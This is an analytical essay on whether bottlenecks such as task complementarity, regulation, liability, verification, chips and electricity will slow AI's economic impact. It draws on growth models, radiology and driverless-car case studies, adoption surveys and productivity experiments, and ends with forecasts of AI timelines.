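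The economist Eli Dourado reaches a similar conclusion from his own mistaken forecast. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* quotes him recalling that, in the days of Windows 98, he watched a surfer online at about one frame a second and decided that online video would never work. He was wrong, but he says he would have been right if he had predicted only that online video would not add much to economic growth. In this view, the largest industries face legal and social limits that better technology doesn't remove.

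Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports that he was still giving this estimate in a 2026 keynote, with growth rising from 2 to about 2.5 per cent. After 30 years, the extra half point would make a country about 16 per cent richer than it would have been. His evidence is that American growth has stayed near 2 per cent through almost everything. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's similar observation that electrification, antibiotics, computers and the internet all left the long-run growth rate unchanged.

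Erdil and Besiroglu point out that world growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the first farming societies, so a constant rate is the exception. They attribute this to a loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the output fed more people. The loop broke when richer families stopped having more children. AI workers could restart it, because a society can invest its output in making more of them. The argument is weakened by the fact that this loop has only been observed with people, over many centuries. FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) considers their review useful as a thought experiment but limited as a method, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that it applies growth models outside the range where anyone has tested them. Cowen, for his part, admits that he can't explain his 2 per cent regularity.

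### The most that a faster step can add

How much does one slow step hold back the rest? Suppose a surveyor's report takes 100 hours, of which 90 go on calculation and writing and 10 on visiting the site. If AI does the 90 hours of work instantly, a report takes 10 hours and the surveyor can finish ten times as many. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, output rises by the factor

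G = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and G approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − s). Speeding up half the work at most doubles output. Speeding up 90 per cent of it multiplies output by at most 10, and speeding up 99 per cent by at most 100. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law.

Once the AI is fairly fast, covering more of the work raises output much more than further speed does. With 90 per cent of the work covered, a tenfold speed-up gives 5.3 times the output, and even an infinite speed-up gives only 10 times. Covering 99 per cent raises that limit to 100 times. *Interesting shallow round up* gives the example of an economy that produces think-pieces and buildings. If AI speeds up the writing a hundredfold and leaves construction unchanged, the economy only doubles.

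Under the formula, if AI takes over one percentage point of the original work each year, output in such a chain grows by about 1 per cent a year at first. It grows by 11 per cent in the year the share rises from 90 to 91 per cent, and doubles in the year it rises from 98 to 99. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer people who think slow automation rules out explosive growth, since automating the last tasks raises output the most. The pattern also means that decades of modest growth would be consistent with both sides' views.

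### How easily can one thing replace another?

The surveyor can't swap site visits for more calculation, but some swapping is possible in a whole economy, and economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.5 and AI-made work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to human work, buyers use 0.5 per cent more AI work relative to human work. The share of their money that they spend on whatever got cheaper falls when σ is below 1 and rises when it is above 1. The ceiling formula assumes that σ is 0, which means they can't swap at all.

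Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this idea to AI and called the tasks that people still do the weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out a simple case. Suppose machines become infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. For σ below 1, output rises by the factor

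G = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 per cent. Half of all the work people do, used as a stand-in for cognitive work, is a third of the economy. Infinite productivity there would raise output by 19 per cent with the same σ, and would more than triple it if σ were 0.75. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

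The phrase "nothing else changes" matters a great deal here. It means that the lawyers and analysts whose tasks disappear don't move to other work. Erdil and Besiroglu let everyone move to the tasks that remain, and their formula is

G = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

Dividing the second formula by the first gives 1/(1 − s), the surveyor's gain. This is the gain from moving the freed workers, for any value of σ.

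| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 90 per cent | 2.7 times | 27 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99 per cent | 7.2 times | 720 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

So two economists can accept the same model, automate the same 90 per cent of the economy and disagree about whether output nearly triples or rises a hundredfold. The true answer probably lies between the columns, since some lawyers could become good nurses or electricians after a few years' training and others could not. (Jones and Tonetti's full model does let workers move. The 19 per cent comes from a warm-up exercise, but people quote it on its own.)

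The evidence on σ is better than one might expect, but it doesn't settle the matter. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies with a mean of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They also note that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent while computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if σ is below 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87. All of these estimates come from older machines. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026), which models labour markets in developing countries, tries values from 0.8 to 1.6 for how easily AI replaces formal workers, because nobody has measured this in the region it covers.

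That range describes AI replacing a worker, though, while Jones and Tonetti's 0.3 describes one task replacing another. Both numbers can be right, since a robot might replace a bricklayer perfectly even though bricks can't replace plumbing. In that case, the ceiling lasts only as long as there are some tasks machines can't do.

### Will the weak links go too?

In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation spreads over time, including to research. They run it with two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth rises slowly to about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches almost 10 per cent by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. This second run starts from 4.2 per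 cent growth, about twice the actual rate. Income becomes infinite only if machines can eventually do every task. If 3 per cent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which the model sets at 0.5 per cent a year.

In the slower run, the future with full automation and the future with permanent human tasks look the same for 75 years, so no one could use data from that period to tell them apart.

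The results are also sensitive to their inputs. To find how much work machines had taken over since 1950, the two economists had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each one became automated. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at their respective tasks. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1. The long-run growth rate depends on a measure of feedback, Φ, which captures how strongly growth breeds the ideas that cause more growth:

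g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, which the model sets at 1 per cent. In the slower run Φ is 0.95, so growth approaches 19 per cent a year over centuries. At 0.9 it would approach 9 per cent, and at 1 or above it would have no limit. This method could easily get Φ wrong by a few hundredths.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has one general stock of ideas improving every task, on a pattern fixed in advance. Coey argues that real inventors would work on the bottleneck tasks because those pay the most. Rosenberg made the same point about Fairbairn's riveting machine, and Jones comes close to conceding it in the slides *AI and Economic Future*, which note that bottlenecks are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns. High returns did help to remove most of the historical shortages, but they don't show whether a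 machine that can comfort a confused old man at night is five years away or fifty.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since software engineering already seems to be moving toward them, and a separate stock of ideas about AI, so that AI can speed up its own improvement. Another suggestion is to let people and machines do a task together, so that better machines make the remaining people faster, as spreadsheets did for accountants. Coey admits that suggesting these changes is much easier than building them.

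Some models describe how automation could overcome bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn from the data that their own use produces. If tasks are complements, capital flows to the tasks where machines are weak, data build up there, and automation spreads until it covers everything. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The result depends mostly on that condition. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest scenario that Jones presents. The main reason for the difference is a belief that automation will come sooner, and an equation can't settle when it will come.

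### Where more skill may not help

Every reply so far treats the bottleneck as work that people or AI could learn to do. But where the bottleneck is law, liability or trust, the scarce input is often permission or a person who will take the blame.

Erdil and Besiroglu treat such limits as a share of tasks that AI never takes over, for example because hospitals must keep a doctor in charge or because nobody trusts AI to act alone. If people keep a quarter of tasks and σ is a third, their formula implies that output can rise at most eightfold. Spread over 25 years, that is about 9 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. They accept that this combination could block explosive growth, but consider these values pessimistic guesses.

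They also doubt that restrictions last. From the 1780s to the 1840s England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got machines, blueprints and people out of the country until Parliament gave up. They think control of AI will look more like nuclear arms control, which is leaky, than like the regulation of nuclear power, because governments will fear falling behind.

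The English bans are a weak guide to most of the relevant rules. England was trying to stop foreigners from using machines they badly wanted, in places it didn't control. A rule that a doctor must sign a prescription applies at home, to pharmacies the government can inspect, and many patients like it. Rationing of landings at LaGuardia survived for decades under similar conditions. The arms-control comparison is reasonable for military AI, but nuclear power seems a closer match for hospitals, courts and schools, since a country can keep human judges for a century without becoming militarily vulnerable. Competition would still weaken such rules if neighbouring countries got visibly better medicine at a tenth of the price.

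Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* cites an argument by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu that once AI does the work for almost nothing, the limit becomes people's capacity to check it and answer for it. If checking a contract takes a fifth as long as writing one, a lawyer who leaves all the drafting to AI but still checks every contract can handle at most five times as many. Where work is easy to test, as much software is, a machine can do the checking too. Where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, firms that stop hiring juniors because AI writes the first drafts will also stop training people to check those drafts, so the supply of checkers will shrink.

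Telephone callers overcame their distrust of dialling through experience, and they found out within seconds if they had dialled a wrong number. An AI that diagnoses patients takes longer to build a good record, however capable it is, because a patient may not find out about a wrong diagnosis for three years.

Another possible bottleneck is the physical world. Aghion and his co-authors point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have made modest gains and run up against Carnot's theorem, a law of physics that caps the efficiency of any heat engine. They also doubt that ideas are unlimited. An AI could read far more of the existing research than any scientist, but that wouldn't increase the number of ideas there are to find. They also give a counter-argument, that a superintelligent AI might find ways to speed up physical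 invention itself.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that towns cover only about 1.5 per cent of habitable land. China has sustained growth of around 10 per cent a year for long periods, so they don't think it absurd that an economy with AI's help could expand its factories and power stations by 30 per cent a year. That is three times the fastest sustained growth on record, and each site would need planning permission. On their figures, output could grow about a hundredfold before land ran short, even if nobody learned to use land better. At 30 per cent a year, that would take less than 18 years.

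## How have bottleneck arguments about AI fared so far?

Most bottleneck arguments about AI concern the 2030s or later, so nobody can check them yet. However, the dates for two forecasts made in 2016 have passed. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, expected AI to outdo radiologists within five or ten years. Car makers expected to have driverless cars on the road by 2021. Neither forecast took much account of bottlenecks, so their errors give some idea of how much bottlenecks mattered.

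### Radiology ten years after Hinton's advice

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, his neural-network method, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, judges the prediction separately from the advice.

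Hinton's prediction about radiologists can be partly defended. He said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In 2017 the model CheXNet spotted pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Companies have since released tools that beat radiologists in benchmark tests on hundreds of diseases, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

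The advice was bad. The United States had 34,328 practising radiologists in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, an increase that only just kept up with population growth. Radiologists' average pay rose by 9 per cent in 2025, to $571,000. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all jobs.

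If hospitals had stopped training new radiologists in 2016, a rough calculation suggests there would have been about 12 per cent fewer radiologists in 2026 than in 2021. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so new arrivals would have stopped from about 2021. The American College of Radiology reports that 2.5 per cent of radiologists left practice in 2022, and the calculation assumes they kept leaving at that rate for five years without being replaced. Caseloads grew by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025.

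Good image-reading software didn't reduce the need for radiologists, in part because it performed worse in hospitals than in tests. Most of the 700 or so models that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared could look for only one condition in one type of image, and their accuracy could drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. These were faults in the technology itself, and newer models that handle many tasks may fix them.

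Doctors also used the software badly, as they had used an earlier generation of it. In 1998 the FDA approved programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms. From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 extra for each mammogram they read with one, and by 2010 radiologists used them on about 74 per cent of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read films with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without prompts found 68 per cent. Many in the first group seem to have assumed that a film with no prompts showed no cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

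Rules about responsibility would apply even to a perfect model. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, and one has a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". Digital Diagnostics, which sells a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, dealt with the insurance problem by promising to pay for harm from its software's errors. Few other companies have done this, and independent AI readings are still too rare to affect how many radiologists hospitals need.

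Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. By Amdahl's law, instant interpretation would let each of them handle at most 1/(1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56 times as many cases. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. Someone who spends 90 per cent of the day reading could in principle handle ten times as many cases, so the 2012 figure may understate how much of the work AI could replace.

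The tools in use have saved much less than that. One company's software drafts the conclusions of radiologists' reports, and its co-founder says this saves them close to an hour per shift. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for medical imaging AI, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check every spot it marks. About 30 per cent of American radiologists routinely used AI in 2025, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026).

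Faster reading also leads doctors to order more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, Vancouver General Hospital's radiologists became 27 per cent more productive on X-rays and 98 per cent more productive on CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60 per cent, and no radiologists lost their jobs. The same happened to programmers when better tools made software cheaper.

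If AI read every scan instantly, the next shortage might be of the technologists who operate the scanners. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026), Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, who both run training programs for such jobs, estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than the 3,500 they would expect.

Someone could have argued in 2016 that hospitals would still need as many radiologists in 2026 because the rules make a doctor responsible for each reading. The forecast would have been right, but the evidence can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the software's weaknesses, because few products have been good enough to test the rules.

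### Driverless cars

In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals, available to taxi services in high volumes by 2021. BMW, Intel and the camera maker Mobileye had just promised a driverless car by the same year, but with a steering wheel. *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (Durbin, 2016) also reports that Ford decided to skip cars that need a driver to take over in an emergency because its engineers could not find a way to keep the driver alert enough.

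In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) tracks 20 forecasts that car and technology executives had made by 2017. None of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

Brooks was too cautious himself, though. In 2018 he predicted that no big American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running something very close to that in San Francisco. Brooks concedes that the service came eight years early, but objects that the cars get help from remote staff and can't always stop where the passenger wants.

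Waymo has grown quickly since. In January 2026 it served five cities, and Brooks thought it had a good chance of reaching ten that year. By September it was open to the public in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it had about 4,000 cars, up from 1,500 in May 2025, and gave more than half a million paid rides a week. It reportedly plans to multiply its fleet by five in 14 months (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If "high volumes" means tens of thousands of cars, what Ford forecast within five years will have taken at least 11, and another company will have done it.

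Driverless cars were delayed mainly because driving was harder to automate than executives expected. Accidents also caused delays. In 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and General Motors closed the business the next year. Regulators also approve new areas in batches. California did not give Waymo permission to expand across 18 counties until August 2026.

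The need for remote staff limits Waymo less than it seems to. According to state regulator's figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026), Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California from July to September 2026, and remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times, or about once every 206 miles. If each stop took five minutes of a person's time and the cars averaged 15 miles an hour, the staff would have worked about 13,500 hours to support 2.2 million hours of driving, so one person could look after about 165 cars.

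That is an average, but Waymo has to staff for the worst day. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars came to more than 7,000 dead traffic lights and often asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo then changed the software so that the cars would ask less often, which lowers *a*, the human attention each mile needs. Waymo also needs people to clean and charge the cars, and it pays gig workers about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

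The limit on driverless taxis provisionally counts as **moved**. Removing the person from the driver's seat took about seven years, counting from Brooks's 2018 forecast to the end of 2024. The supply of cars and permission to enter new areas now seem to matter more. Demand could be the next limit, at least in California, where 47.9 per cent of the miles Waymo drove that summer had no passenger aboard. Possible reasons, according to Hubbard, include a fleet too large for demand and preparations for new areas.

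### Is AI spreading faster than the computer did?

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) finds that 53 per cent of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16 per cent use it daily. The two surveys are compatible because the Census Bureau counts every business equally, whatever its size, and employees often use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it.

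A year earlier, 45 per cent of employees used AI at least a few times a year and 10 per cent used it daily (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Daily use is therefore growing much faster in relative terms, by about 60 per cent in a year.

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming compared generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) with older technologies by asking Americans the same form of questions about it that government surveys had asked about computers and the internet. They date each technology from its first mass-market version: IBM's personal computer in 1981, the commercial internet in 1995 and ChatGPT in late 2022.

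| About three years after launch | Adults who used it at all | Workers who used it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer (1984) | 20% | 25% |
| Internet (1998) | 30% | – |
| Generative AI (August 2025) | 55% | 37% |

Gallup's question, which defined use more loosely, gave 45 per cent in the same month that the stricter survey gave 37. If that 8-point gap has stayed the same, about 45 per cent of workers used generative AI in late 2026 by the stricter definition. American workers reached that level with computers around 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC came out, whereas generative AI would have reached it in less than four years.

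The comparison favors AI in one way, because people can try it free on a phone or computer they already own, whereas a personal computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars. But the 1984 workplace figure includes terminals connected to mainframes, which some offices had used for years before 1981.

### Heavy use, small effects

Fast adoption has not yet produced large economic effects. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. Gallup finds that only a small share of employees strongly agree that AI has transformed how their organisation works, and its *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports benefits mostly in individual tasks. This resembles the pattern David saw in offices that bought personal computers but kept their old routines.

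The national figures are harder to interpret. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, American labour productivity grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4 per cent a year since 2022. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) say the improvement probably comes from factors that predate generative AI. A rough calculation supports them. If the 16 per cent of employees who use AI daily each saved one hour in eight, and nobody else saved any time, the country would save 2 per cent of its working hours. Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared, that would add about half a percentage point to annual growth, or about half of the improvement, and an hour a day is a generous guess.

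The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, looks instead at spending on AI, using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate GDP with and without the data-centre boom. He finds that construction and equipment have raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported, and that the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6 per cent. These are effects on demand, which would reverse if the boom ended. Furman sees early signs that AI is raising productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large".

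Some of the gain could be unmeasured so far, as in the productivity J-curve, so low early figures don't show whether later gains will be large.

### What do the experiments find?

Controlled experiments give a better idea of what AI does for one person's work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe et al., 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. A random group received an AI assistant inside the email, meeting and writing software their firms already used. By the second half of the experiment, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. The study found no change in the amount or mix of tasks people did.

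People can answer email faster on their own, but they need colleagues to agree before they cancel a meeting or give a task to someone else. The experiment gave the assistant to scattered individuals, so it had little chance of changing how a team worked. The result is what we would expect from the integration argument, but it doesn't show what would happen if a whole firm reorganised around the tool.

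Programmers have had larger gains and one notable loss. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an assistant that suggests the next lines of code completed 26 per cent more tasks, though this estimate has a wide margin of error.

The research organisation METR got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They accepted fewer than half of its suggestions and spent time checking the rest. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster,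 which is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

Newer tools changed the result. In *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR estimates that programmers returning for a second experiment took 18 per cent less time with AI and new recruits 4 per cent less, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. Both probably understate the gain, because many programmers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI.

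### From writing code to checking it

These experiments tested AI as a programmer's assistant, but at the leading AI companies, AI now often writes the code with programmers' help. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it themselves.

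Forty-five times as much code doesn't mean 45 times as much useful software. If coding is at most half of a project, as Ware estimated, even instant coding could at most double output. But AI now does some of the other half. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. If people still did the other 74 per cent at their old speed, output would rise by at most 35 per cent. AI speeds up much of that work too, so the true gain is probably larger.

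At companies like Anthropic, the bottleneck in software development has moved from writing code to choosing what to build and checking the result. Few companies have Anthropic's advantages. It is young, its staff know its model better than anyone, and computers can test much of what they produce.

In security, too, the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Finding a flaw in a program used to take a skilled person days or weeks, and AI now finds thousands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws that its AI found. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 per cent were therefore marked as fixed, though the list may lag behind the repairs.

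The limit on security work has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Much of the world's shared software depends on a few volunteers. AI can write a repair, but the volunteers still have to trust it and make sure it doesn't break something else. A large company can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

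### Memory chips and electricity

AI companies' own growth depends on physical inputs. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the United States will spend $10.3 trillion on data centres, chips and power for AI between 2025 and 2032. That would be 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railway, highway or telecommunications booms took.

The shortage of memory chips affects even people who never use AI. Data centres have tied up about half of the available memory chip capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, whose forecasts appear in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026 and shipments to fall by about 14 per cent. Phone buyers have so far borne much of the shortage because AI companies can outbid them.

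Electricity is a slower problem. Data centres used about 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023, and the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected a share of 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $333 for 2027–28, the most the rules allowed, and the grid still fell about 6,600 megawatts short of its target. Changes to the auction rules and the closure of old plants account for part of the rise.

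Data-centre owners have begun to install their own gas turbines, much as American factories in 1909 generated most of the power for their motors. Engineers are also lowering *a*, the electricity needed per use. Google reported in 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. Use can easily grow faster than efficiency improves, since an AI agent that works on a task for hours consumes far more electricity than one request.

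It is too early for a verdict on chips or power. Both shortages have raised prices, and neither has stopped the companies from expanding.

### Which limits bind now?

A limit binds if relieving it would soon lead to more use. Limits on memory, chips and power probably bind AI companies and their heaviest customers, because they keep paying more for all three. Cheaper chips would do little to increase AI use at most other firms. Any business can already subscribe to a good AI model for less than it spends on phones, yet Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

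Some of those firms may have no use for AI, in which case no bottleneck is holding them back. Others have a use for it but haven't reorganised around it, and for them the evidence so far supports the integration argument. Gallup finds that employees report larger gains where AI fits into existing systems and managers support it. The survey can't show whether the support or the gains came first, since managers may support AI most where it already works.

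Training more people to use AI would probably help less than reorganising their work. The office workers in the 2025 experiment learned to use the assistant well enough to save two hours a week, but their jobs stayed the same. In hospitals, even reorganisation would not be enough, because Medicare would first have to agree to pay for scans that no doctor had read.

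## What does the record imply for AI timelines?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability or have a stated effect, and they often don't distinguish between three dates. The capability date is when AI can do some kind of work as well as the people who do it now, at a price somebody would pay. The wide-use date is when a large share of the people and firms that could use AI for that work do so. The impact date is when that use measurably changes things such as output, productivity or employment.

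In radiology, the dates for capability, adoption and job losses are already years apart. Software beat radiologists at spotting one disease in 2017, about 30 per cent of American radiologists routinely used AI in 2025, and hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists in 2026. The 2017 result did not mean that job losses were close. It covered only one disease, so software that could do the whole job was also further off than it seemed.

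Nine of the eleven historical forecasts with a verdict concern wide use, such as whether people would get telephones, cars or computers that already worked. The other two, about electric machine tools and the gains from computers, concern impact. None was a forecast that engineers would take a long time to make the technology work, so the cases are almost no help with the capability date. The electric car comes closest, because its short range was a fault of the battery. That range is also the only limit that held.

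People have also made bottleneck arguments about AI's capabilities. In 2013, Frey and Osborne predicted that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan for every contingency in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, notes that later developments in AI overturned this prediction.

### A date plus a lag

The simplest way to combine the dates is

I = C + L

where C is the capability date, L is the lag and I is the impact date. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI can do most office work by 2030. A lag of 40 years, roughly the time from the first power stations to the boom in factory productivity, puts the impact in 2070. A lag of 5 years puts it in 2035. Two people can therefore agree completely about the technology and still disagree by 35 years about the economy.

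Most forecasters would give some weight to both. In the table, a short lag is equally likely to last any number of years from 0 to 10, and a long lag any number from 20 to 60.

| Chance that the lag is short | Median lag (years) | Median impact date | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 2070 | 40 |
| 25% | 33 | 2063 | 31 |
| 40% | 27 | 2057 | 26 |
| 60% | 8 | 2038 | 19 |
| 75% | 7 | 2037 | 14 |
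| 100% | 5 | 2035 | 5 |

Raising the probability of a short lag from 40 to 60 per cent cuts the median by 18 years but the average by only 7. The median jumps because no lag in this example lasts between 10 and 20 years. So one forecaster can say 2038 and another 2057 when they disagree only about whether a short lag is slightly more or slightly less likely than a long one. Their forecasts would be more informative if both published the two scenarios and the probability of each.

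The answer also depends on the starting date. The 40 years for electricity are counted from when motors were still crude. By 1901, only about 20 years before the boom, factory owners had good reports of what a motor on each machine could do. If AI starts doing office work well in 2030, 20 years is the fairer comparison, and the impact date moves from 2070 to 2050.

### What if AI does some of the integration?

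Suppose AI can do a share f of the work of integration, k times as fast as people can. The lag becomes

L′ = L × (1 − f + f/k)

This is Amdahl's law again, with years in place of hours. If the lag L is 40 years and AI does its share of the work k = 10 times faster, AI that does a quarter of the work cuts the lag to 31 years. Doing half cuts it to 22, three quarters to 13, and 90 per cent to under 8. Each extra tenth of the work takes off 3.6 years. Making the AI faster matters much less, because if it does half of the work, even infinite speed only cuts the lag from 22 years to 20.

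What the record implies for AI timelines depends on what causes the adoption lag. Factory owners in 1905 were largely waiting for old buildings and equipment to wear out. A law firm's lag may come mostly from moving records, writing software and training staff, and AI can help with all of those.

The formula also assumes that the steps come one after another. If they all run at the same time, the slowest step sets the lag. Suppose a hospital needs three years to rebuild its records system and eight years to get its insurers to change their payment rules. If it does both at once, the whole change takes eight years, even if AI cuts the rebuild to three months.

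Generative AI has reached American workers about three times as fast as the personal computer did, so the lag before wide use has shrunk. Profits and productivity have barely responded, and nobody yet knows whether the lag between wide use and economic impact has shrunk too.

### Do bottlenecks slow AI research itself?

Another kind of bottleneck argument is that AI research will run short of something, which would delay the capability date and therefore the other two. Erdil (2025) makes this argument in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, against the idea that AI will soon automate its own development and then improve extremely fast. He is one of the two economists who defended explosive growth, so he isn't sceptical about AI's eventual effects.

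Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as office work in general, because real projects are much messier than writing code. He also thinks research needs experiments, which take computing power and data. As with Cowen's drug trials, ten times as many ideas don't allow ten times as many experiments. A laboratory can pick better experiments or use less computing power and data for each one, but Erdil notes that many important improvements in AI software work only at large scale, so small experiments can't test them. He gave about a 10 per cent chance that at some point in the next decade progress in AI software would speed up tenfold for several months while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubled. He also called his arguments "not very strong".

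The AI companies have since published measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, using ratings from the company's own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

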